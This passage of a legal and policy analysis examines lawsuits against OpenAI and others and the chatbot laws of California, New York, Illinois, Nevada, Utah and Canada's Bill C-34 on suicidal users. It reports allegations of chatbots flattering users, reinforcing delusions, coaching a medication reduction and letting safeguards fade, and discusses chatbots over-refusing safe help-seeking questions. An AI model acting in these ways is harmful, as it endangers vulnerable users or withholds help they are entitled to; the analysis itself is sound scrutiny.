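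OpenAI replied that it has age-specific protections that many competitors lack, that no system can be perfect, and that it wants rules for the whole industry. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that OpenAI also said teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That average is weak evidence about the heavy users in the lawsuits.

The incidents in the complaints may all predate ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August (Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026)). If so, OpenAI could still owe penalties for past conduct, but the states would need newer evidence, such as Common Sense Media's tests, to justify court orders about the current product.

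### Why the cases against Meta matter

The states are using an approach that has already worked against Meta. A New Mexico jury ordered the company to pay $375 million for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children when, the state argued, it knew they were not. In August 2026 a judge added $567 million. The same month, Meta agreed to settle with nearly every state for up to $18 billion and promised stronger protections for children.

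A state suing OpenAI for deception mainly has to show that the company misled the public, so it can seek penalties without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of a family's case. Causation still matters if the state seeks damages for injuries or relies on public nuisance.

Penalties are set per violation, so the total depends largely on whether a judge counts each misleading statement once or counts every person who saw it. New Mexico's law allows up to $5,000 per violation, so the jury's award implies at least 75,000 violations. Arkansas is seeking $10,000 per violation from OpenAI, which would total $750 million for the same number of violations.

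Both sides will probably use OpenAI's own publications as evidence. The company admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards weaken in long conversations, and it has published declines in its safety scores. The states can use this to show that OpenAI knew about the risks, while OpenAI can say that it did not hide them. OpenAI's statements to parents in its advertising and app store pages will matter more, because few parents read system cards.

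### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The federal government has moved more slowly. On 11 September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about companion chatbots. It asked how they test for harm to children, make money from engagement, enforce age limits and tell parents about risks. The FTC can demand information for a study like this without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

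The FTC does not appear to have published findings from its chatbot inquiry or brought a case as a result. Its study of social media companies under the same power began in December 2020 and led to a report in September 2024. At that pace, the chatbot findings would arrive in the middle of 2029, long after today's models have been replaced.

### Do lawsuits make chatbots safer?

Companies have often changed their products soon after someone sued them.

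| Lawsuit | Later change | Time after filing |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia, October 2024 | Character.AI's suicide lifeline pop-up and hourly reminder | about 2 months |
| Garcia, October 2024 | Character.AI's announcement that it would end open-ended chat for minors | about 12 months |
| Raine, August 2025 | OpenAI's post on planned safeguards | same day |
| Raine, August 2025 | ChatGPT's parental controls | about 1 month |
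| Raine, August 2025 | Retrained default model for ChatGPT | 38 days |
| Shamblin, November 2025 | OpenAI's announcement that it would retire GPT-4o | about 12 weeks |
| Gavalas, March 2026 | Google's mental health changes to Gemini | about 1 month |

The Shamblin case concerns a 23-year-old whose family blames GPT-4o for his suicide, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025).

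The timing suggests that litigation contributed to these changes, but some came too quickly for the suit to be their only cause. OpenAI is unlikely to have recruited more than 170 clinicians, written new guidelines and retrained a model in 38 days. It had probably started earlier, and the suit may have made the work more urgent. Other changes also had possible causes besides litigation. OpenAI gave low use as a reason for retiring GPT-4o, and Character.AI's ban came a day after senators announced their bill.

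Other changes came before the relevant lawsuit, or without one. OpenAI promised Canada new procedures for police referrals in February 2026, two months before Tumbler Ridge families filed seven lawsuits, which Michigan Public (2026) reported on 29 April. Anthropic added its crisis banner although none of the families discussed here had sued it. It may have wanted to avoid being sued next, in which case lawsuits influence companies in a way that the table can't show. The best evidence of this influence would be companies' internal plans from before and after each filing, which plaintiffs can demand in court.

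Lawsuits have probably led companies to add safety features sooner, but there is much less evidence that the lawsuits have made those features work well. Common Sense Media found serious faults in ChatGPT's parental alerts more than a year after the Raines sued.

Critics object that settlements hide facts. Garcia's case could have shown what Character Technologies knew about the risks, but most of that may never become public. The problem is smaller when a state sues, because states usually publish settlement terms. Judges can also unseal evidence before trial, as one did with the Tumbler Ridge chat logs. Families are entitled to settle, but legislators could require companies to report serious incidents to a regulator whether or not anyone sues.

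Juries also decide one case at a time. A verdict can establish that a design harmed one person without settling what the company should build instead, and courts in different states could issue conflicting orders about the same chatbot. A statute can set one rule in advance, and some statutes now let injured people sue when a company breaks the rule. Lawsuits are more useful for harms that legislators did not foresee, which probably included delusion reinforcement before 2025.

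Suing companies over what they disclose may also make them disclose less. If OpenAI's published test scores become the states' main proof that it knew about a danger, its lawyers may advise it to stop publishing them. California law may similarly discourage safety improvements. Its courts generally won't let a plaintiff use a later improvement to prove negligence, but since *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) they have allowed such evidence in strict liability cases. The court in *Ault* reasoned that a mass producer would not leave a product dangerous, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep evidence from one plaintiff. The quick changes after the Raine suit fit that reasoning.

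The most serious objection to these lawsuits is that fear of liability could make chatbots refuse to talk to people in crisis. The Raines treat OpenAI's move away from refusals as misconduct, but clinicians often want a chatbot to stay in the conversation. A jury will hear about the person who died, not the users who felt better after talking. Cantor and colleagues found that some website chatbots already avoid safe questions from people who want help with suicidal thoughts. Courts could reduce this risk by distinguishing between a chatbot that keeps listening and one that gives dangerous information or encourages suicide. California's test of risks and benefits allows for that distinction, because a company can present evidence that its design helped people. To use that defence well, OpenAI would need data on what happened to users after their conversations, which it has not published.

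## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

By September 2026, twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots, meaning chatbots that can sustain a human-like relationship with a user over many conversations. New York and California passed the first of these laws, and both require a crisis protocol, a fixed procedure for responding when a user shows signs of suicide or self-harm. These two laws require fairly little, since ChatGPT was already referring suicidal users to a helpline before either took effect. Illinois instead banned AI from providing therapy.

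### California's SB 243

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025, about two weeks before Character.AI announced its ban on minors. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) covers AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by sustaining a relationship over several interactions.

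The law excludes bots that companies use only for customer service, business operations, productivity, internal research or technical help. It also excludes smart speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotion, and video game characters that can talk only about the game and can't discuss self-harm.

The duties fall on whichever company offers the chatbot to Californians, so a studio that builds a game character on Claude needs its own protocol. This is useful because Cantor and colleagues found that models are often less guarded outside their makers' own websites.

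A company may let a companion chatbot talk to users only if the company maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. When a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the chatbot must refer them to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. The company must also publish details of the protocol on its website.

California's SB 243 doesn't specify how many suicidal users the software has to detect, or what should happen if someone ignores the referral. ChatGPT gave Adam Raine helpline numbers, so it might satisfy the referral requirement today. His parents would have a better argument under the law's broader duty to prevent suicide content.

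If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them that they are talking to AI. It must also remind them of this and suggest a break at least every three hours during continuing use. The company has to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct. It has to tell adults that the chatbot isn't human only if a reasonable person might think it was. The duties to minors apply only when the company knows that a user is a minor, so a company that never checks ages may owe them to fewer users.

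From 1 July 2027, companies must report every year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must describe their protocols and give the number of crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. The office will publish the data.

SB 243 also lets injured people, and not only the state, sue under the statute (a private right of action). A successful plaintiff can get a court order, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. Plaintiffs do not have to prove the size of their loss to receive the fixed sum, but they still have to show that the violation injured them. If a court counted each of Adam Raine's 377 flagged messages as a violation, the fixed damages would come to $377,000. Families usually seek far more than that for a death, so the fixed sum matters most for lesser injuries, where a lawsuit might otherwise cost more than the plaintiff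 could recover.

Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. According to a summary by the California Legislature, one would have required companies to undergo regular independent audits and to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot brought up suicide. According to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly, child psychiatrists supported the bill at that stage, while the technology trade groups TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it.

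Legislators dropped the audits and both counts from SB 243 before passing it. In September 2026, however, Newsom signed a law that makes independent audits compulsory for chatbot developers. They must also assess the dangers their products pose to children and explain what they have done to remove them (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

### New York's two laws

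New York's first AI companion law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. It defines an AI companion more narrowly than California's law does. Under the New York State Legislature's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), an AI companion simulates a human relationship by remembering earlier interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters.

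The company must make "reasonable efforts" to detect and address expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and refer the user to a crisis service. Mondaq, a legal news site, points out that the law doesn't define an "expression" of self-harm or explain what is reasonable beyond the referral. A company could argue that it had made a reasonable effort even if its software recognised only explicit statements. This could matter for a teenager who only hints at suicide, because chatbots in the SAFE-Teen tests often missed such hints.

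New York requires a notice telling users of any age that they are not talking to a human. The notice is required at the start of an interaction, but no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day that go into a suicide prevention fund. A full year of violations could cost about $5.5 million, which might ruin a small companion app but would be modest for OpenAI.

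*New York Assembly Bill A06767* (2025) would have required a protocol for users who expressed possible physical or financial harm to other people, but the enacted law covers only suicide and self-harm.

On 28 October 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second law that applies to minors and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) covers any generative AI system that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in ordinary language, which would include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It bans twelve features, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. For example, a chatbot may not tell a minor that it is alive or has human emotions, encourage secrecy or isolation, or promote suicide, self-harm or disordered eating.

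The second law also bans flattery and sycophancy but doesn't define either, so it is unclear whether praising a good essay would count. The state's attorney general can write rules to settle such questions.

Companies can't take a user's word that they are an adult. They must offer at least two ways to check age, including one that either doesn't need a government document or keeps the user anonymous. A company must withhold the features banned for minors until it has checked a user's age. Adults who never prove their age will therefore get the same protections as teenagers, which could help adults like Jonathan Gavalas.

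Two of the bans could make chatbots less safe for teenagers. One stops a chatbot from using information about a minor's mental health that it learned more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. This should prevent a delusional theme from carrying over through memory, but read literally, it would also prohibit OpenAI's temporary safety notes.

Another New York ban covers unprompted questions about a user's emotions that go beyond a direct response. The chatbots in Bentley and colleagues' study already asked too rarely whether users were in danger, and this ban could make companies more reluctant to let chatbots ask. New York should state that its bans allow safety notes and questions about suicide.

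### Illinois and Nevada ban AI therapy

In August 2025 Illinois passed a law that restricts therapy to licensed professionals. In a press release from Illinois House Democrats (2025), Barbara Hernandez, a state representative who backed the law, compared chatbots that imitate therapists to people who pretend to have medical training.

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* prohibits anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing, session notes and finding outside resources, provided they remain responsible for the results. They need the patient's written consent if they record or transcribe a session and use AI to help.

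In Illinois, a therapist may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make therapeutic decisions, or produce a treatment plan that the therapist hasn't reviewed. Therapists also may not let AI "detect emotions or mental states". This may stop them from using software to flag suicidal messages that clients send between appointments, which could be one of the technology's more useful applications.

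After a hearing, the Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy.

It is less clear how the Illinois law applies to ChatGPT. The law defines therapy as a service to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental health, which could describe many conversations in which ChatGPT comforts a user. But OpenAI can say that it doesn't offer therapy, and the law seems to be aimed mainly at products that do. It doesn't specify how a chatbot should respond to a suicidal user.

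Nevada's similar law took effect on 1 July 2025. Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) forbids companies to offer AI that they have "specifically programmed" to provide mental health care. That wording probably excludes most general-purpose chatbots. Companies also may not claim that their AI can provide such care, or knowingly program it to make that claim. They can be fined up to $15,000 per violation. The law also bars public schools from using AI to do a counsellor's mental health work, and requires the state to publish advice on when people who use AI for support should see a professional.

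### Utah regulates mental health chatbots

Utah allows AI to offer mental health support under certain conditions. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), in effect since May 2025, covers generative AI that holds conversations like those with a therapist, if its supplier says it can help with mental health or a reasonable person would believe it can.

Utah requires the chatbot to disclose that it is AI before first use, again after a gap of more than seven days, and whenever a user asks. The supplier may not sell users' messages or use them to target advertising, though the chatbot can recommend a therapist. The state can fine a supplier up to $2,500 per violation.

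The law also offers suppliers a legal defence if they write a safety policy, file it with the state and follow it. Licensed therapists must help develop and review the chatbot. The supplier must test that the chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed professional, and must have protocols for an acute risk of physical harm and for danger to "users or other individuals".

This is much more detailed than SB 243, but optional. A supplier can operate in Utah without a crisis protocol if it does without the defence. The defence covers only claims of unlawful or unprofessional conduct under Utah's licensing law, so it would not protect a company from a family's wrongful death suit. A supplier may also struggle to show that its chatbot is as safe as a therapist, because few studies follow users after their conversations.

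| Law | If a user says they want to die | Threats to others | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | The chatbot must refer them to a crisis service | No duty | Injured people can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
| New York, 2025 | The company must make reasonable efforts to detect this and refer them to a crisis service | No duty | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day |
| New York, 2026 (minors) | The chatbot may not promote or facilitate suicide | No duty | Attorney general, up to $25,000 per violation |
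| Illinois | No specific duty | No duty | State regulator, up to $10,000 per violation |
| Nevada | No specific duty | No duty | State regulator, up to $15,000 per violation |
| Utah | A protocol is optional but necessary for the legal defence | The optional protocol must include them | State regulator, up to $2,500 per violation |

None of these laws would have required OpenAI to call the police about Jesse Van Rootselaar.

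### Medical devices and unlicensed medical advice

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disease. An FDA advisory committee has been considering whether generative AI tools for mental health qualify, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*. The FDA does not appear to have adopted a general rule for these products.

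A test based on the maker's intention has the same weakness as the Illinois and Nevada laws. A company that claims its app treats depression may have to prove the app is safe and effective, while a company whose general chatbot gives similar advice to far more people can avoid that burden by saying the chatbot isn't a medical product.

Several plaintiffs are challenging this position in court. A 2026 lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health struggles, and that this advice led to a crisis (CBS News, *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*). In another lawsuit, a former pastor from Florida accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" (Kent, *Man sues OpenAI, alleging bad medical advice*). He alleges that ChatGPT's safety disclaimers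 faded as he kept using it.

The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer from Seattle who had epilepsy and died of a seizure, sued OpenAI in October. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* that Wan had been sending ChatGPT more than 1,500 messages a week.

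The licensing argument has some force because ChatGPT, unlike a medical textbook, gives advice about a particular person's symptoms and drugs. A disclaimer also means little if the next paragraph tells the user what dose to take. But proving unlicensed practice might not be enough to win the case. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), New York's highest court ruled that treating a patient without a licence did not in itself prove negligence, although the state later changed that rule by statute. Plaintiffs would still need to show that the advice was bad and that it caused the harm.

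A ruling that treated any personal answer about health as practising medicine could also lead OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from telling people that their symptoms need urgent care. Courts could avoid this by distinguishing between explaining a treatment and telling a user to change one without consulting a doctor.

### New duties in other states

State legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, 2026). Arizona's governor vetoed one of them, a companion chatbot bill, in June (MultiState, *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026).

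*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the twelve laws that passed. All of them require a suicide and self-harm protocol and a disclosure that the user is talking to AI. Nine take effect in 2027.

Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require companies to escalate when a user shows repeated or severe signs of crisis. Oregon requires companies to use clinical expertise in deciding how the chatbot should respond if someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. This requirement addresses the main gap in SB 243 and fits the allegations in the Raine case much better than another helpline number would. Oregon also lets individuals sue for $1,000 per violation, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

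Some of the twelve laws extend the protocol to severe emotional crises, eating disorders or violence against others. A company required to have a protocol for violence does not necessarily have to call the police, but it must at least decide what its chatbot will do.

Washington goes further than California by requiring reminders every hour for minors. It also bans "manipulative engagement techniques" for minors, such as imitating a romantic partner or asking for gifts to maintain the relationship, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

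Connecticut has one of the strictest rules, which bars companies from offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. Even the best chatbot in the SAFE-Teen tests sometimes failed, so a harmful reply is foreseeable from any of them. If courts read the rule literally, it could keep teenagers off most chatbots.

Colorado requires companies to use commercially reasonable methods to estimate users' ages, and Georgia requires the same of services that may produce sexually explicit content. Colorado also restricts chatbots from posing as other professionals, such as dietitians and lawyers. At least five more states have followed Illinois, Nevada and Utah with laws on chatbots that offer, or claim to offer, mental health care. Tennessee's, in force since July 2026, bars AI from presenting itself as a licensed mental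 health professional.

### Federal bills and attempts to override the states

Congress has not passed a law on companion chatbots. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the best-known proposal, the GUARD Act, in October 2025. It would bar minors from companion chatbots and require companies to verify users' ages. As introduced, it would also allow fines of up to $100,000 for companies whose chatbots encourage minors to harm themselves or engage in sexual conduct.

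Supporters will have to reintroduce the bill if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. A national rule would spare companies from checking a dozen definitions. But barring minors would not protect suicidal adults, whom SB 243 and New York's first law already cover.

The federal government has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year limit on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked for a federal law to override many of them, but said it should not override child safety laws.

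Canceling a state statute takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, so an executive order can't do it. By early April 2026, Congress had not overridden the states and the task force had not sued any of them over an AI law, according to the newsletter Intelligibberish (2026). States have continued to legislate despite Trump's warnings.

If Congress overrides state AI laws but exempts child safety, only parts of the existing state laws could remain in force. California's reminders for minors would probably survive, but its crisis protocol might not, because it applies to everyone. Most of the people in the delusion cases were adults, so Congress should exempt crisis protocols as well.

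### Is there evidence that the laws work?

New York's first law has been in force for 13 months and California's for 11, but neither state appears to have announced an enforcement action or penalty under its law. This may be because companies are complying or because nobody has looked closely. The first annual reports required by California's law aren't due until July 2027.

The changes companies have made are also hard to attribute to the laws. OpenAI retrained its default model and introduced parental controls before either law took effect, and Character.AI announced its ban on minors a week before New York's law took effect. Companies may have expected regulation, since both legislatures had been debating it for months, but they were also facing lawsuits.

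Outsiders can partly check a company's published protocol. For example, they can read Anthropic's and test whether its crisis banner appears when it should. But SB 243 doesn't require companies to disclose what share of suicidal users their software fails to detect.

There seems to be no large study of compliance. The closest evidence comes from Common Sense Media's tests of ChatGPT for Teens, in which nearly a quarter of replies to prompts about suicide and self-harm named no hotline. SB 243 requires a referral whenever a user expresses suicidal thoughts. Some of the prompts may not have expressed such thoughts, so the replies don't prove that OpenAI broke the law, but regulators should investigate results like these.

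Differences between states could provide better evidence. From January 2027, Washington will require hourly reminders for minors, while California requires them every three hours. Researchers could compare how much time heavy teenage users in the two states spend chatting before and after the change, provided companies follow each state's minimum rather than adopt hourly reminders everywhere.

### Which chatbots the laws cover

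Critics worry that laws on "companions" may not cover the general-purpose chatbots involved in most of the cases. An analysis of SB 243 for the California Legislature contrasted ChatGPT and Gemini with services marketed as companions, such as Replika and Character.AI. OpenAI could cite the analysis to argue that legislators did not intend the law to cover ChatGPT.

The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims argues that a chatbot's purpose does not determine whether SB 243 covers it. This is the better reading, because the statute's coverage depends on what a chatbot can do, and its business exemption applies only to bots with no other use. ChatGPT can clearly meet some users' social needs.

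It is less certain which chatbots New York's first law covers. It exempts systems designed and marketed primarily for efficiency, research or technical assistance, and a chatbot that never asks unprompted questions about emotions might not meet its definition. New York's second law removes most of this doubt for minors. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska also use broader definitions, based on whether a system simulates human conversation. A law about suicidal users should use a definition like theirs, because a person in crisis needs help whether or not the chatbot was marketed as a friend.

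### Why counting referrals is not enough

California's reports will show how many referrals each company made but not whether the referrals helped anyone. A company whose chatbot misses more suicidal users could look better because it reports more referrals. Suppose two companies' chatbots each have 10,000 suicidal users. The first chatbot shows a crisis hotline to 9,000 of them and to 1,000 people who were not at risk. The second shows it to only 2,000 of its suicidal users, but also to 18,000 people who were writing fiction or doing homework. The first company would report 10,000 referrals and the second 20,000.

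Supporters of SB 243 can answer that even a crude count of referrals gives the public information it lacks today. They can also object that tracking users after a crisis would invade their privacy, but California could ask for more data without identifying anyone. Companies could report how many people opened a chat with a counsellor after a referral, and an independent auditor could estimate how many suicidal users the software missed. Legislators would have to amend the law first, because it limits the reports to the items it lists.

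### Free speech

Companies could challenge these laws under the First Amendment, though no court appears to have ruled on such a challenge to SB 243 or New York's laws on AI companions. The disclosure rules are probably the easiest to defend. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their services, and a notice that a chatbot isn't human seems to fit that description.

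New York's ban on certain chatbot features for minors is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge because it restricts particular kinds of reply, including flattery and "personal opinions". In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, ruling that states have no general power to restrict the ideas children see. A company could argue that a chatbot's opinions deserve the same protection.

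New York could reply that it is regulating how a product behaves, and that a chatbot has no opinions to express. Judge Conway's early ruling in the Garcia case gives that argument some support. The state's case looks strongest for the bans on promoting suicide and encouraging isolation, and weakest for the bans on opinions and flattery. The law allows a court to strike down some of the bans and keep the others.

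### Losing access to support

The Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that Nevada's law could deny people a safe and effective new treatment. The concern is reasonable, because the randomised trial that Moore and colleagues cite suggests that a therapy chatbot can help, and many people can't afford a therapist or would have to wait months for one.

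*AI regulation in Nevada*, from the Nevada chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, defends the ban, arguing that companies were offering "therapy" without credentials, oversight or accountability. Social workers have a financial interest in limiting competition from chatbots, but they are right that a distressed person can't easily tell a tested product from an untested one.

The bans may also push some users towards less suitable chatbots. A company that involves clinicians and openly offers a therapy chatbot has to stay out of Illinois, but people there can still take the same problems to ChatGPT, which was not designed as a treatment.

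Utah's approach preserves more access, and it would protect users better if the state made the safety policy compulsory and checked that companies followed it. Illinois and Nevada could keep their bans but exempt any chatbot that the FDA had authorised as a treatment. Companies would then have a reason to run clinical trials, and patients could tell which products had passed one.

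## Canada's bill on chatbots in a crisis

Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The bill would require a chatbot to stop its conversation with a suicidal user before referring them to a crisis service. California and New York also require a referral, but they let the chatbot continue the conversation. The bill is Canada's third attempt at a law on online harms, according to Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa. The first ended after a consultation in 2021, and the second lapsed when Parliament closed before the 2025 election.

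Bill C-34 is not yet law. As of 5 December, the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to turn to amendments in the new year, according to *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* by the media policy blogger howardalaw (2026). The governing Liberals have a majority, so the minister responsible, Marc Miller, will largely decide which amendments pass. The bill then needs approval from the full House and the Senate.

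### Which chatbots the bill covers

*Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) defines a chatbot service as an AI system that people in Canada can reach through a public website or app. To qualify, the system must answer in ordinary language without a fixed script, and users must be able to treat it as a friend, partner or therapist over several conversations. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini almost certainly meet this definition, so Canada would avoid much of the American argument over whether a general assistant counts as a companion.

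However, the duties apply only to services with a "significant number" of users, and the bill leaves that number to the cabinet. The cabinet could also add a smaller service that poses a significant risk of harm, but until it did, small companion apps like the ones Australia's regulator criticised might have no duties. In *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*, the blogger arcanistzed points out that the definition may also miss AI that people use through a device, such as a talking toy that could form a relationship with a child without any website or app.

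Chatbot companies would have to build in any protections for children that the new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, prescribes. The bill's best-known measure, a ban on accounts for children under 16, applies to social media, not chatbots.

### The duties on content and behaviour

The bill would require companies to take adequate measures to reduce the risk that their chatbots produce harmful content. It lists seven kinds of such content, including content that incites violence. Its entry on suicide covers only content that could lead a child to self-harm, so only the separate duty on harmful behaviour could cover a message encouraging an adult to die by suicide.

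That duty covers chatbots that encourage suicide, self-harm or serious violence, whatever the user's age. It also covers chatbots that pass themselves off as human, or that pose as licensed professionals and give advice a user could reasonably rely on. Companies would have to guard against manipulative techniques that deepen a user's attachment in a way that may encourage the user to withdraw from other people or lose touch with reality.

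These rules fit some of the earlier cases better than others. Jonathan Gavalas allegedly came to see Gemini as his conscious wife, which is close to the attachment the bill describes. GPT-4o's replies to Michael Lines are less clearly covered, because a chatbot can agree that a man is the son of God without using any technique to keep him engaged. The rule about professionals applies only when a chatbot pretends to be one, so ChatGPT could still give detailed advice on medication if it didn't claim to be a doctor. The Commission could add other behaviours to the list, and it should add reinforcing delusions first.

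### The crisis duty, step by step

The crisis duty begins when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, an intention to self-harm, or an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone. Unlike suicidal thoughts, violent thoughts alone do not trigger the duty, which sensibly leaves out people whose violent thoughts are unwanted.

The chatbot must then "immediately interrupt" the conversation, a phrase the bill doesn't define. Anthropic's crisis banner appears while Claude keeps replying, and a regulator might decide that this doesn't count as interrupting. It is also unclear whether the chatbot may resume afterwards, and how often it must interrupt someone who mentions suicide in every message. Anthropic waits about two hours before showing its banner again, which may be too long if each of those messages requires an interruption.

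The chatbot has to direct the user to a crisis service that suits the situation, is currently available and offers contact with a human. For suicide, the obvious choice is 9-8-8, a national helpline that takes calls and texts at any hour. Deciding where to send someone who intends to hurt another person is much harder. Suicide counsellors may have little training in handling such threats, and few people planning an attack will agree to phone the police.

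A chatbot can interrupt at the right moment only if software checks every message, although the bill does not require companies to search their services for harmful content. If the software missed a message that called for an interruption, the company could avoid a penalty by showing that it had exercised due diligence.

### Three messages

The duty clearly applies if a user writes, "I've decided to end my life tonight." The chatbot must then stop what it was doing and offer 9-8-8 or a similar service. A vaguer message, such as "everyone would be better off without me", probably expresses a suicidal thought too, but chatbots often miss such hints.

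Another user writes, "One more meeting like that and I'll kill myself." Almost nobody would take this literally, and a company could argue that it expresses no real intention. But the bill makes no exception for jokes, and some people joke about thoughts they really have. A friend would ask whether the person was all right, but the chatbot may not have time to ask, because it has to interrupt at once if the message does express a suicidal thought. Companies worried about penalties will probably interrupt people who are joking as well as people in danger.

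Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot, "My narrator is suicidal. How might his sister notice?" The novelist has expressed nothing about themselves, so the duty doesn't apply, and a good answer might teach readers to recognise warning signs. But people sometimes describe themselves as a character, which is one reason to offer a helpline anyway. Anthropic already shows its banner to people writing fiction about suicide. A banner delays the novelist by a second, but repeated interruptions could make the chatbot useless for writing the book.

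False alarms would be common. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking, or about 500 in a million. If software caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the rest, it would interrupt correctly 450 times and wrongly about 5,000 times, so roughly 11 of every 12 interruptions would be mistakes.

### Does interrupting people help them?

Interrupting a chatbot conversation can help only if the crisis service the user reaches is effective. *An Evaluation of Crisis Hotline Outcomes* (Gould, Kalafat and colleagues, 2007) assessed 1,085 suicidal callers to US crisis lines. The callers became less suicidal during the call, and those the researchers reached again some weeks later reported less hopelessness and psychological pain. The study had no comparison group, because refusing to answer calls would have been unethical, so some callers might have improved anyway.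 Still, this is decent evidence that people who reach a counsellor benefit.

Many people who receive a referral never use it. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) ran a randomised trial on Koko, then a peer support app. Their software identified users in crisis and gave them details of crisis services, but only 21.8% of these users said they were very likely to use the services. The most common reasons for not using them were that users just wanted to chat or that their thoughts were too intense.

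Some users in the trial also received a short automated exchange about what was discouraging them from using crisis services. Among people who answered a follow-up a few hours later, this exchange was associated with a 23% increase in the use of those services. More than half didn't answer, so the true effect could be smaller or larger.

The trial suggests that what a chatbot does right after a referral matters. If 1,000 people in crisis were like Koko's users, about 780 would not be very likely to contact the service. A chatbot that ended the conversation at that point would leave them without help and could not ask what was stopping them.

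A warm handover, in which the first helper stays until the second takes over, might work better than giving someone a phone number. The closest good evidence comes from hospitals. Stanley, Brown and colleagues (2018) compared emergency departments for US veterans. At some, staff wrote a safety plan with each suicidal patient and phoned them after discharge. About 3% of these patients showed suicidal behaviour in the next six months, compared with about 5% of patients who received usual care. The study did not randomly assign patients, and a chatbot is a very different first helper, but the result supports keeping in touch until someone else takes over.

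Bill C-34 requires a chatbot to direct the user to a human but does not require a warm handover, so the user has to make the call. A company could offer a warm handover by opening a live chat with a counsellor inside the app and keeping the chatbot available until the counsellor answered. With the user's permission, it could also pass on a short summary so that they didn't have to explain everything again. No published trial seems to have tested warm handovers with a general-purpose chatbot.

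No one appears to have run an experiment on what happens when a chatbot cuts off a suicidal user, but related research gives reasons for concern. Blanchard and Farber (2020) surveyed therapy clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists, and 70% said they feared practical consequences, above all being hospitalized against their will. Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024) interviewed 19 people who used AI chatbots for their mental health, and some described safety messages as a kind of rejection. People who expect disclosure to end the conversation may well disclose less, though neither study shows that interruption causes harm.

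Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded the group Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, nevertheless wants chatbots to recognise distress, point users to help and then end the conversation, according to CKOM. He told Global News that the bill was an important first step, provided it was well drafted and its regulations worked in practice.

The case for a hard stop is reasonable. Safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer, and ending the conversation prevents the chatbot from encouraging the user to die. A regulator could also easily check whether a chatbot had stopped, but would struggle to judge whether thousands of continued conversations had been helpful.

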